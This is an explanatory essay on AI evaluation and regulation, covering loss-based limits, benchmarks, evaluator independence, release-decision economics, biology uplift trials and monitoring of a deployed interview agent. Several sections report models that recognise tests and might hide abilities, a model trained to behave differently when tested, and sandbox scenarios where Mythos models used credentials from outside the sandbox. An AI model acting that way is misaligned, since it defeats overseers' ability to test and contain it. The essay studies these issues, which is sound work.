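In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a research measurement, to set safety limits. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in five would have a loss of 1.61. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the model's perplexity, which is 5 in this example. Lower is better for both measures.

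Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

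The main problem with using loss as a limit is that it does not reflect the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave well. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and was far more capable. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to train models to a loss much lower than GPT-4's, the agreement would have allowed GPT-5.2.

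Comparing different companies' models is also difficult, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company's system splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and its model has a loss of 1.5 per token. Another company's system splits it into 1,200 tokens and its model has a loss of 1.625 per token. The total loss over the passage is 1,950 for both models, so they predict it equally well, but the second looks worse because its perplexity is 5.1 against 4.5. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem, though companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

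Loss can still be useful for regulation. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers a limit on loss much better than a limit on computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. A limit could also combine loss with tests of the finished model, and Pachocki's proposal includes measurements other than loss.

Public safety benchmarks can mislead when companies cite them as proof of safety. Suppose one version of a model refuses 97% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a benchmark, and another refuses 99%. The developer can reasonably use the result to choose the second version. If a rule requires 98%, the second version also complies, but someone who tries 100 times, with a 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Real attackers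 may do better, because they don't pick requests at random and can repeat whatever works.

A rising score on a safety benchmark may not mean that a model has become safer. According to *What is a benchmark?*, Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capability. A company could therefore present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety, which critics call "safetywashing".

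People who design school and psychological tests have long held that a test is valid only for a particular use of its scores. A reading test can be valid for placing children in classes but invalid for deciding which teachers to dismiss. A similar principle applies to an exemption in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer can skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. Comparing scores is sensible if the danger comes from what the model can do. But two models with identical scores may differ in how readily they deceive their users, which the benchmark was not designed to detect.

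*When can we trust model evaluations?* makes a related distinction between evaluating a model's capabilities and evaluating its aims. Watching a model's behaviour may be enough to find out what it can do. But to find out whether it has the aims its developers intended, evaluators probably need to understand its internal workings, because a model with other aims could behave well during a test, especially if it recognises the test.

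Even for capabilities, tests give much better evidence of danger than of safety. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no current evaluation can establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. If testers get a model to design a working cyberattack, they know it can do so, but if they fail, someone with better tools or more patience may still succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and testers would find it 60% of the time if it did. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls only to about 9%.

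How much a clean result should reassure anyone therefore depends on assumptions about how hard the testers tried and who might try harder. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state these assumptions openly and defend them. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) would first work out how someone could use a model to cause harm, then design the test around that. Both proposals would help a regulator, who otherwise sees a score without knowing which attackers it covers.

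### Do evaluations delay the rules they need?

Some of the strongest opposition to AI evaluation comes from people who think that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that testing a model for dangerous abilities helps only if someone has to act on the result. Apollo Research's own account of how its work reduces risk assumes that regulations will require outside audits, and action when the results are worrying. The critics reply that such regulations don't exist, and that evaluation attracts money and talent that could otherwise go into campaigning for them.

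One of their two further complaints is that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A company carries on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when, they argue, the company should have to show that its work is safe. The British institute says that its tests do not aim to certify any system as safe.

The other complaint is that evaluators depend on the developers. Developers decide when evaluators get access and on what terms, and people move between jobs at both. METR's chief executive has said that its early tests were not meaningful oversight, partly because it had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no formal permission to alert anyone.

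The first premise applies Larson and Berliner's rule to AI, and it is mostly right. The claim that the rules are missing has become harder to defend, because the EU's code requires external evaluation, the Commission can now penalise developers, and SB 53 makes a developer's published promises binding. New York and South Korea have also passed AI laws. But most of these rules don't require a developer to stop after a bad result, so a narrower version of the complaint still holds.

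Critics have also said that no government had ever blocked or postponed a model because of an outside evaluation, but there is now at least a partial counterexample. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), US congressman Ted Lieu has said that the Commerce Department used an export law to delay the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of their hacking abilities. Lieu called this awkward, since the law was written for another purpose. The delay shows that officials will act on evidence about a model's abilities even without a suitable rule, but not that outside evaluators supplied the evidence.

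Defenders of evaluation say that good regulation is a chicken-and-egg problem. Legislators hesitate to require a test that nobody knows how to run. If evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make companies work with them. American drug regulation also developed in stages. Companies could once sell almost anything as medicine, and Congress did not require proof that drugs work until 1962, after a public scandal and decades of weaker laws. Defenders also say that evaluators helped get some existing AI laws passed and implemented.

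The disagreement about crowding out depends on how much advocacy raises the chance of a law and how much worse a law works if no evaluators are ready. Suppose a binding law has a 20% chance of passing, and would do only half as much good without experienced evaluators. Money spent on evaluators then doubles the expected benefit, even if it doesn't affect the law's chances. To match that, the same money spent on advocacy would have to raise the chance of a law from 20% to 40%. But if evaluators could be trained within a few months of the law passing, the case for paying them in advance would be much weaker.

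Nobody has good estimates of either quantity, and it is also unclear how many people who are good at testing models would be good at lobbying. The complaint about independence seems stronger to me than the one about crowding out, because an evaluator that can lose access to models by publishing bad results has a reason to soften them, whatever its staff would otherwise do.

### Ngo's criteria for a useful test

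Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, worried in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals* (2024) that many evaluations existed because people felt that something had to be done. Ngo judges a proposed test by four criteria, and often saw proposals that failed them all:

1. Researchers can measure the thing rigorously, with a design simple enough that onlookers can see nobody rigged it.
2. The test gives useful results across a wide range of abilities, instead of only when a model is close to some threshold.
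3. It covers abilities that are clearly worrying, such as hacking or deception.
4. It leads to useful responses.

On the fourth, Ngo thinks that if nobody knows what action a result should lead to, working that out is often more valuable than building the test. Ngo also expects product releases, demonstrations and near-disasters to prompt more action than evaluations do.

The second criterion suits science better than compliance, since a regulator needs a threshold that a model either crosses or does not. An evaluation can serve both purposes if researchers measure on a continuous scale and the regulator picks a point on it as the threshold. Everyone can then also see models approaching the threshold before they cross it.

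Later events have weakened Ngo's example for the third criterion. In 2024 Ngo thought that tests of whether AI can automate AI research would worry only people who already feared an AI catastrophe. Others replied at the time that the idea would stop sounding like science fiction once it began to happen. By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for compulsory tests of this ability, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

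### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed tying decisions about releasing AI models to test results. He called for compulsory tests of frontier models (the most capable ones), like those for aircraft, with the government blocking or reversing the release of any model that failed (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

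Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, extends this to models that a company has not released. It outlines five elements of a possible law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe in more detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
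2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before it could help build its successors.
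5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The power to block training matters because a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before the public sees it. A test just before release comes too late to affect this internal use.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. He argues that testing is a fixed cost, which a large company with one family of models can absorb, but that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

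How serious this is depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei's proposal concerns frontier models, so it should not cover most small ones. But safety advocates point out that people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards. A law that tries harder to deal with that danger will burden more small developers, which strengthens Sacks's objection.

In August, Sacks had already attacked compulsory testing before release, comparing it to queueing at an American driving licence office, in remarks that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces. He expects the delays to let China win. A legal deadline for completing each test would limit the delays, but an understaffed agency might then approve models it had barely examined.

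In September Sacks also told Anthropic and OpenAI that they needed nobody's permission to slow down, because they were the frontier. In the same post, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he accused METR of being intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Critics who want far stricter rules also doubt METR's independence. Amodei answers that if companies slow down voluntarily, a single company that refuses could put the public at risk. Anthropic has still taken some steps alone, including a 14-day wait before a new model can help with research on its successors.

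Others think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz supports compulsory testing but asks what would make it effective, since the main developers already test their models and use outside evaluators. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

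Under an earlier draft bill from Anthropic, the government could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developers' control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only federal judges in Washington could order one.

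Under that bill, a model stays in use unless the government proves it dangerous, so an inconclusive test changes nothing. Under the fifth element of Amodei's November outline, a company that reaches a threshold has to stop until it shows that its safeguards are good enough, which means it can't resume after an inconclusive test. Since tests are much better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out, many results will be inconclusive, and the choice of default may matter more than the quality of the tests.

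Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

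## When is testing an AI system worth its cost?

An AI developer about to release a model can act on what it already believes or, like the council with its training scheme, pay to find out more first. Laws and agreements require some developers to test, but they still have to decide how much more testing to do and how to act on the results.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Extra safeguards would prevent the harm but cost $1 million, partly because they would also block some innocent requests. Releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $30 million.

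If the developer skips the safeguards, its expected loss is 10% of $30 million, or $3 million. Without a test, it should therefore add them for $1 million. It should drop them only if the chance of danger is below one in 30, or about 3.3%.

Now suppose a test detects 90% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. It flags the model 13.5% of the time, and the developer then pays for the safeguards. If the test finds nothing, the chance of danger falls to about 1.2%, so the developer releases the model without them. This turns out to be a mistake 1% of the time. The expected loss is:

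0.135 × $1 million + 0.01 × $30 million = $435,000

The test cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $435,000, so the developer should pay up to $565,000 for it.

A test that detects only 60% of dangerous models is worth nothing here. When it finds no danger, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 4.5%, which is too high to justify skipping the safeguards, so the developer adds them whatever the result. The test is useful only if it detects more than about 71% of dangerous models.

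That cutoff depends on the other figures in the example:

| Change to the example | Sensitivity needed | Value of a test with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | $565,000 |
| False alarms rise from 5% to 25% | 77% | $385,000 |
| Safeguards cost $200,000 | 94% | $0 |
| A dangerous release costs $300 million | 97% | $0 |
| The chance of danger is 30% | 92% | $0 |
| The chance of danger is 2% | 8% | $473,000 |

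A test can stop being worth its cost when the possible harm is greater. If the harm would be $300 million, the developer would keep the safeguards even after a good result from this test, so it has no reason to buy the test. The same is true when the safeguards are cheap.

If the chance of danger is only 2%, the developer would release the model without safeguards by default. Even a weak test is then worth running, because an alarm could change that decision. Weak tests are therefore more useful to a regulator dealing with developers who tend to skip safeguards than to a cautious developer.

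### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that the developer knows the test's sensitivity. If it believes the sensitivity is 90% when it is 60%, and drops the safeguards after every good result, its expected loss is about $1.3 million, so it would have done better not to test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could cause such an error, because the model might hide an ability or behave unusually well. Suppose the test catches 90% of dangerous models that do not recognise it and none of those that do. If more than about 22% of dangerous models recognise the test, its sensitivity falls below the 71% cutoff. Recognition can also cause false alarms, because a model may misbehave when it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

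Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one of Anthropic's evaluations. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5% of the time in every condition. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

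How often models say they are being tested varies widely with the test and the method of counting. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* gives a rate of about 13%, while another of Anthropic's measures rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are minimums for how often models recognise tests.

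To estimate how well models can distinguish tests from real use at best, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models directly in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether an interaction seemed to serve a practical purpose or to measure the model. They chose up to five questions for each model, because different wordings worked best for different models. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three families of commercial models, the newest model did best.

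Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how often models recognise tests unprompted, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. But this assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one developer's traffic.

A model's recognition that it is being tested makes the test less sensitive only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changed little when reasoning models said they were in a test, and another by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

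Anthropic found a larger effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the model's internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. According to Transformer, Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model focus more on its ethical principles, and that it isn't trying to fool the evaluator.

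A small average effect is only partly reassuring, because a harmless model will behave much the same whether or not it recognises the test. The sensitivity of a test depends on how dangerous models respond, and researchers have few known examples to study, though they can build some. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This shows that the method can work when researchers already know what behaviour the model is hiding.

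Recent results from Anthropic show how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested most often, so it could have behaved better partly for that reason. However, Claude Opus 5.5 voiced suspicion less often and had almost the same rate, 3.3%, which suggests that most of the improvement is real.

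If a model recognises only some tests, evaluators can compensate by running more of them. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 20% of real conversations. It always behaves well when it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves equally often in both settings. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests is then a quarter of its rate in real use. If it misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, 300 tests have a 53% chance of catching it, compared with 95% if it misbehaved as often in tests as in real use. Running 1,200 tests restores the 95% chance. But if the model recognises every test, running more won't help, and the evaluators need more realistic scenarios or evidence from real use.

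According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was sensible if the model had only behaved well. Bad behaviour would still have been worth reporting, because a model that misbehaves when it seems to recognise a test may well misbehave at other times too.

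### When a developer cannot rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, although it had not established that the new model needed them. Anthropic's safety framework requires them unless the company can show that a model is far enough below a capability threshold. The main concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

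Anthropic's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the stronger safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out needing them. As in the invented example, Anthropic kept its safeguards because the evidence was too weak to justify dropping them. The tests still affected the decision, since weaker results could have left Opus 4 with the same protections as Sonnet 3.7.

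Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 included programs that check requests and answers, which used more computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The company also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so those tests could save money and inconvenience.

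Adopting the safeguards early also gave Anthropic practice before it was sure it needed them. Once a developer has built a system for blocking dangerous requests, applying that system to the next model probably costs less. As the invented example shows, cheaper safeguards make it less worthwhile to test whether a model needs them.

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards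 for the public version of that model.

Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 did not determine which protections it used for Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company introduced measures against both kinds of risk, although it judged that the model had reached only one threshold. If a developer will add the safeguards anyway, testing whether the model has crossed CB-2 has little value for that decision. The test may still help the developer plan for later models or decide who should get less restricted access. The essay proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks, which would give developers something to act on before a model crosses the final threshold.

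In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Its evidence included two exercises, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, in which experts used the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. In one exercise 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

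Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with the decision but asks what result would have led to a different one. Each model does somewhat better than the last, and the company judges whether the improvement is enough to cross the threshold. He doubts this method will detect a sudden jump in advance.

Without a stated threshold, nobody outside Anthropic can estimate how likely the exercise was to change the decision, or what it was worth. Although a single number might leave out useful evidence, such as the experts' descriptions of the model's mistakes, Anthropic could still say in advance what kind of report would change its decision, for example one that graders scored 6 or higher for feasibility.

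Applying a numerical threshold still takes judgement. Anthropic's framework also includes a threshold for AI doubling the company's rate of progress in AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that AI made this progress 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The estimate is for an unreleased internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in capabilities. When analysts recalculated the figure 100 times, they got 2 or more in 32 cases. Anthropic first said that it did not believe its use of Mythos 5.2 had doubled progress. The day after the release, it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

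An estimate of 1.88 is below the threshold of 2, but there is roughly a 32% chance that the true figure is above it. The developer should therefore take the precautions if wrongly going without them would lose it more than about three times what they cost.

### What a laboratory trial adds to a set of questions

Question sets are a cheap way to test what a model knows about biology. Leading models already do better than experts on some of them. But a person who wants to make a virus also needs manual skill, working equipment and the ability to notice mistakes.

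In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with the practical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

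The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants.

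Participants with AI did have higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for another task. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, participants with AI thought it had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while those without it had become more convinced that it would have helped.

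The trial directly measured what people could do with the models and showed which parts of the work the models helped with. A developer could not have learned this from exam scores. But the trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time in a fully equipped laboratory.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, so it does not show that the models made no difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This implies roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubled success. If a developer considered a doubling dangerous and faced the costs in the invented example, it should keep the safeguards, because 13% is well above the 3.3% threshold.

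A cheap test can help a developer decide when to pay for an expensive one. Return to the invented release decision, and suppose a question set that costs almost nothing detects 98% of dangerous models but also flags half of the harmless ones. A laboratory trial costs $200,000, detects 90% of dangerous models and flags 5% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the errors of the two tests are independent. The average total cost, including harm, safeguards and testing, is then:

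- $608,000 with the question set alone;
- $635,000 with the trial alone;
- $574,000 if the developer runs the trial only on models that the question set flags.

This works only while some models do badly on the questions. Once every new model scores high enough to raise the alarm, the developer learns nothing from the questions and has to base the decision on the trial. Something similar may be happening with biology. In April 2026 Anthropic combined automated questions with expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision from outside the company, noted that the judgement depended on evaluations that require a lot of human work.

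A trial can also make later question sets more useful by showing how exam scores relate to success in the laboratory, but a single trial can show this only for the models it used. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and several more capable generations of models have followed. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether the gap between scores and practical results has narrowed.

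### Testing a system already in use

Developers and their customers also need to know whether a system keeps working after release. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews, in batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine aspects of each interview, including delays, interruptions and sound quality.

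Zhang and Esposito begin with a mathematical model of when such an evaluation has value. The evaluation is worth nothing if the firm cannot repair the agent or has already set its repair schedule, because the agent will then fail just as often as it would have without the evaluation.

An evaluation can be worth less to a firm that can make more repairs. In one example, a firm has one of two equally likely faults, which will cost it 10 unless repaired, and each repair costs 1. A firm that can make both repairs gains 8 without an evaluation. If it knows which fault it has, it makes one repair and gains 9, so the information is worth 1. A firm that can make only one repair gains 4 on average by guessing and 9 if it knows, so the information is worth 5. If a firm can make no repairs, the information is worth nothing.

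micro1 received findings every two weeks but changed the production version of Zara only three times in five months. Two of those changes came in the second half of July, after three months without one. Unless someone made a change outside the usual records, a fault that reviewers noticed in late April would not have been fixed until mid-July. Zhang and Esposito think this suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity for repairs than by a lack of information, although saving up changes for a few large releases would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the bottleneck, adding engineers might have helped more than adding reviews.

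An evaluation can also be useful when it prevents a change. Reviewers scored a pre-release version of Zara, and their weekly average impression fell from 8.5 out of 10 in May to 2.9 at the end of June. The problem never reached production. It is unclear from the records whether the reviews prompted the engineers to reverse their work, because the engineers were testing it too. Scores for the nine specific aspects barely changed during the decline, so the firm would have missed it without the question about overall impression.

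### When the measuring instrument changes

A firm that compares scores over time has to separate changes in the system from changes in the people scoring it. At micro1, one reviewer scored every batch, and a second joined in May. When both scored interviews from the same batches, the second reviewer's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's.

The newcomer's arrival hid almost all of the agent's improvement. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, but after adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a total gain of 0.53 standard deviations from March to August. A manager looking at the raw average could have concluded that five months of engineering had not improved the agent.

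The newcomer was far stricter than the first reviewer about delays, agreed about frozen video, and reported fewer critical failures, so subtracting a fixed amount from one reviewer's scores would not have solved the problem. Zhang and Esposito could estimate these differences because both reviewers worked on the same batches. They recommend that firms give some of each batch to two reviewers and keep at least one reviewer throughout. The same problem arises when an AI model does the scoring, since a new version may be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

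The adjusted scores still do not prove that the agent itself improved by 0.53. According to the job records, the mix of jobs and the way applicants found them changed during the study, so some of the gain may come from different interviews.

### How long a result stays useful

Even an accurate result becomes less informative as the system changes. Zhang and Esposito estimated how fast Zara's reliability changed between batches, excluding the three known changes to production. From this they estimated that the firm's uncertainty would take about five weeks to grow as large as the biggest improvement it had seen around one of those changes, 0.20 standard deviations, though the data are consistent with anything from one to 21 weeks.

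The range is wide because there were few batches and Zara's scores did not change steadily. Most of the unexplained movement came from one jump in late May, when the firm's records showed no change to production. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, the supplier may have updated the underlying model without renaming it, or the interviews may have been different. A result could therefore remain accurate for months or be out of date the next day.

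To decide how often to evaluate, a firm has to balance the cost of each round against the loss from acting on old information. Let c be the cost of a round and h the number of weeks between rounds. In Zhang and Esposito's model, q measures how much uncertainty drift adds each week, and κ is the weekly loss from each unit of uncertainty. The loss therefore grows by κq every week until the next round, and the average weekly cost that depends on h is:

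c/h + κqh/2

The weekly cost is lowest when the interval h = √(2c/(κq)). Suppose a round costs $2,000 and drift adds $250 to the weekly loss each week. The best interval is then √(4,000/250), or four weeks, and the weekly cost is $1,000. Evaluating every two weeks or every eight weeks would cost $1,250 a week, so a rough estimate of the interval is good enough. If drift were four times as fast, the best interval would fall to two weeks.

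The formula is valid only when the sampling error in each round is small compared with the drift between rounds. It also assumes the firm can respond to what it learns. Zhang and Esposito did not know the cost of a round or the loss from unreliability at micro1, so they could not say whether two weeks was the right interval. A firm whose system changes in jumps should also evaluate it after every known change, and keep regular rounds to catch changes it does not know about.

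Developers of the most capable models replace them so quickly that results may need updating for every release. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A trial that takes eight weeks to run and six months to publish cannot inform each release decision, although it may still help people interpret faster tests. Even a test done just before a release may use a different version of the model from the one released. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released.

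### Did the evaluation pay for itself?

Zhang and Esposito looked for evidence outside the reviewers' scores. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. This decline agrees with the adjusted scores, but only some people who have a bad interview complain, and that share may have changed as the applicants changed.

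The reviewers' pay for the evaluation programme averaged $7,806 a month. In September the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if the ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If each ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme covered the reviewers' pay if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. At $25 a ticket, it would have to have caused 73%. Both percentages would be higher if they included the cost of the engineers' time or used the average reduction from June to September, which was much smaller than September's.

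Nobody knows how much the evaluation contributed. The firm evaluated Zara throughout the study, so Zhang and Esposito had no comparison without evaluation, and they do not claim to have identified its effect. The engineers might have found and repaired the same faults from complaints and their own tests. To measure the effect of evaluation, the firm would have had to record which finding prompted each repair and vary the amount of evaluation over time on a schedule set in advance. Evaluating only some of the interviews would not have been enough, because a repair to a shared agent affects all of them.
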